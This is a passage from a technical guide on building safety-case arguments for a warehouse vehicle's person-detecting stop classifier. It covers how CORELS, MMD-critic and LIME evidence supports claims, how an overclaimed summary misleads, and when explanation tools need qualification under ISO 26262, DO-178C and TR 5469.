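A good claim about the stop classifier specifies the network version, the situations it covers and a result that would disprove it. The engineer should also write down her assumptions. One expert Fresz and colleagues interviewed recommended this as a step towards safer AI, noting that developers of conventional software often leave their assumptions unstated.

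An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 describes how developers can include the reasons for an assumption in the argument. They attach an "assurance claim point" to an assumption, a step in the reasoning or a piece of evidence, and explain there why the assessor should have confidence in that item.

Suppose the developers have recorded more crouching workers and more workers without vests, and have retrained the stop classifier to produce version 8. In the safety case, they claim to have looked for weaknesses in how version 8 recognises people within 4 metres and corrected the ones they found. The table shows the part of the argument that involves the three methods.

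| | CORELS | MMD-critic | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The written requirements demand "stop" in every recorded situation that reviewers labelled "stop" | The list of operating conditions covers at least 99 percent of the situations that occur in this warehouse | Version 8 returns "stop" for at least 99 percent of standing workers without vests within 4 metres |
| What the method contributed | The learned list contained a "stop" rule for high speeds that the engineers had not written down | One criticism was an image blurred by dust on the lens, which was not on the list | Explanations for version 7 gave the vest as much weight as the worker's outline |
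| Assumptions | The columns are correct, and so are the reviewed labels | The recording period was typical, and experts notice when a situation is not on the list | The workers, clothing, aisles and lighting in the test are typical |
| Counter-evidence | The learned list left out the 40 crouching workers | Nobody has recorded a worker lying on the floor | Version 7 returned "go" for 31 of 50 workers without vests |
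| Independent test | A separate program compared the requirements with every label and found no conflict | Experts compared 500 new recordings, made at random times, with the list and found none that it did not cover | Version 8 returned "stop" in all of 300 new encounters with workers without vests |

Both 99 percent figures follow from the number of independent trials. At 95 percent confidence, 300 encounters without an error are just enough to support 99 percent, and the 500 recordings would support a slightly higher figure.

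A classifier that misses one worker in a hundred is still far too dangerous to protect people by itself, because even the most lenient performance class in IEC TS 62998-1 permits only about one dangerous output in 400. The fragment therefore does not establish whether the vehicle is safe enough. Another branch of the safety case has to do so, for example by relying on the laser scanner that slows the vehicle near any object.

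The assumption that the labels are correct needs support from outside the data, since all the reviewers may have underestimated the braking distance. The engineer can add an assurance claim point here and attach the results of a braking test in which the loaded vehicle stopped within 3 metres. This supports the requirement to stop for people at up to 4 metres, though she must still show that the remaining metre is enough for the vehicle's reaction time.

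Counter-evidence can make a claim more credible. Version 7 failed the test without vests, so the assessor knows that the test can detect this fault. The list's omission of a worker on the floor is more serious, because the list may cover more than 99 percent of situations and still lack the one most likely to kill somebody. The developers have to add this case from the hazard analysis and test it, perhaps with a dummy, before the assessor can accept that they have looked for the obvious weaknesses.

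The assessor can find out how much an argument depends on explanations by crossing out the row on what each method contributed. Here, the same tests still support all three claims. The assessor loses only the account of how the developers came to suspect the vest, the dust and the missing speed rule, which is useful for judging how thoroughly they searched. If a claim is no longer supported without that row, the developers are using the explanation itself as proof.

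Retraining the network affects only the LIME column, because the claims about the requirements and the operating conditions don't depend on the network. The developers have to repeat the encounters without vests for version 9.

### The same results, overclaimed

The developers could also have summarised their work like this:

> Version 8 is transparent and safe. A certifiably optimal rule list describes its decisions with 97 percent fidelity. LIME confirms that Version 8 recognises workers by relevant features, and MMD-critic shows that the training data are representative.

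Even if the rule list is optimal and the 97 percent figure is correct, every crouching worker could be among the remaining 3 percent. An assessor who checks the figures but presumes that the evidence is relevant would miss this.

The sentence about LIME is harder to check because "relevant features" could mean anything that looks reasonable to the reader. The explanations for version 7 also highlighted a worker and his vest, yet version 7 drove towards most of the workers without vests. The developers would have to say which feature the network does not need and describe a test in which that feature was missing.

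MMD-critic cannot show that the data are representative of the warehouse. If all the recordings come from the day shift, the prototypes can match them perfectly and the night shift will still be missing.

Even if all three statements were true, they would not justify the word "safe", because none of them covers how often version 8 returns "go" when a person is in its path, or what protects that person when it does. The assessor should send the summary back and ask for separate claims, each with its assumptions and a test that could have failed.

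### Whether the explanation tools need qualification

Engineers qualify a software tool by showing that it is reliable enough for its intended use. According to TR 5469, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require this for some development tools. Under ISO 26262, engineers assess whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or prevent somebody from detecting one, and how likely the developers are to notice. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

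ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on confidence in tools that support the AI safety life cycle but, according to its published scope, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. LIME and CORELS both fit a model to data, so developers could dispute whether they count as such tools. The older principle is easier to apply because it depends on what the engineer does with the output.

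| Use | What a fault in the tool could cause | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| LIME suggests counter-examples | The engineer tests the wrong feature and overlooks a dangerous one | Record the version and settings, and also take tests from the hazard analysis |
| MMD-critic selects situations for review | Experts spend their time on ordinary situations | Recalculate the scores of the selected situations, and count the known hazards separately |
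| CORELS drafts requirements | A rule is missing or wrong | Have experts review every rule, and compare the requirements with all the labels |
| A CORELS rule list runs in the vehicle | The vehicle moves when it should stop | Verify the finished list like any other safety-related program |
| A LIME explanation is itself the evidence for a claim | The assessor accepts a false claim | Qualify LIME for this use, or replace the explanation with a test |

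CORELS has an advantage because people can read its output. If engineers verify every rule before using the list, a fault in the program that found the rules doesn't matter much. They have to trust the program only if the safety case relies on the certificate of optimality, since checking the certificate would mean repeating the search. A second program could repeat the search, or engineers could compare CORELS with a complete enumeration on a table small enough to allow one.

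Nobody can check a LIME explanation by reading it, so relying on one as evidence requires more work. TR 5469 names four attributes for assessing simulation tools, which an engineer can adapt to LIME:

- Fitness for purpose: the picture components correspond to the hazards.
- Capability: LIME reveals known faults. The engineer can train a network to rely on a planted cue and check whether the explanations highlight it.
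- Correctness: the program calculates what it should. For the network that needs both the outline and the vest, with equal weights for all four combinations, it should return 0.35 for each and an intercept of 0.025.
- Accuracy: the explanations match models whose workings people know, as in the 2016 experiment with simple models of book and DVD reviews.

MMD-critic can go through a similar correctness test, in which it has to reproduce the prototypes and scores from the example with ten images.

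A program that passes the correctness test can still mislead, as the identical amounts for the two vest networks show. Qualifying the program would not correct this, because the mistake is using those amounts to support a claim about missing vests. The assessor therefore has to examine the choice of method separately from the program's reliability, as Jia and colleagues do in their argument.

The assessor should also ask about the programs that prepare the data. A segmentation program divides the pictures for LIME, an image network may supply the features for MMD-critic, and a person detector may fill in the CORELS column "upright person visible". If that detector is wrong in one picture out of twenty, a table of thousands of pictures will contain hundreds of wrong entries, and even a fault-free copy of CORELS will find the optimal rule list for that incorrect table.
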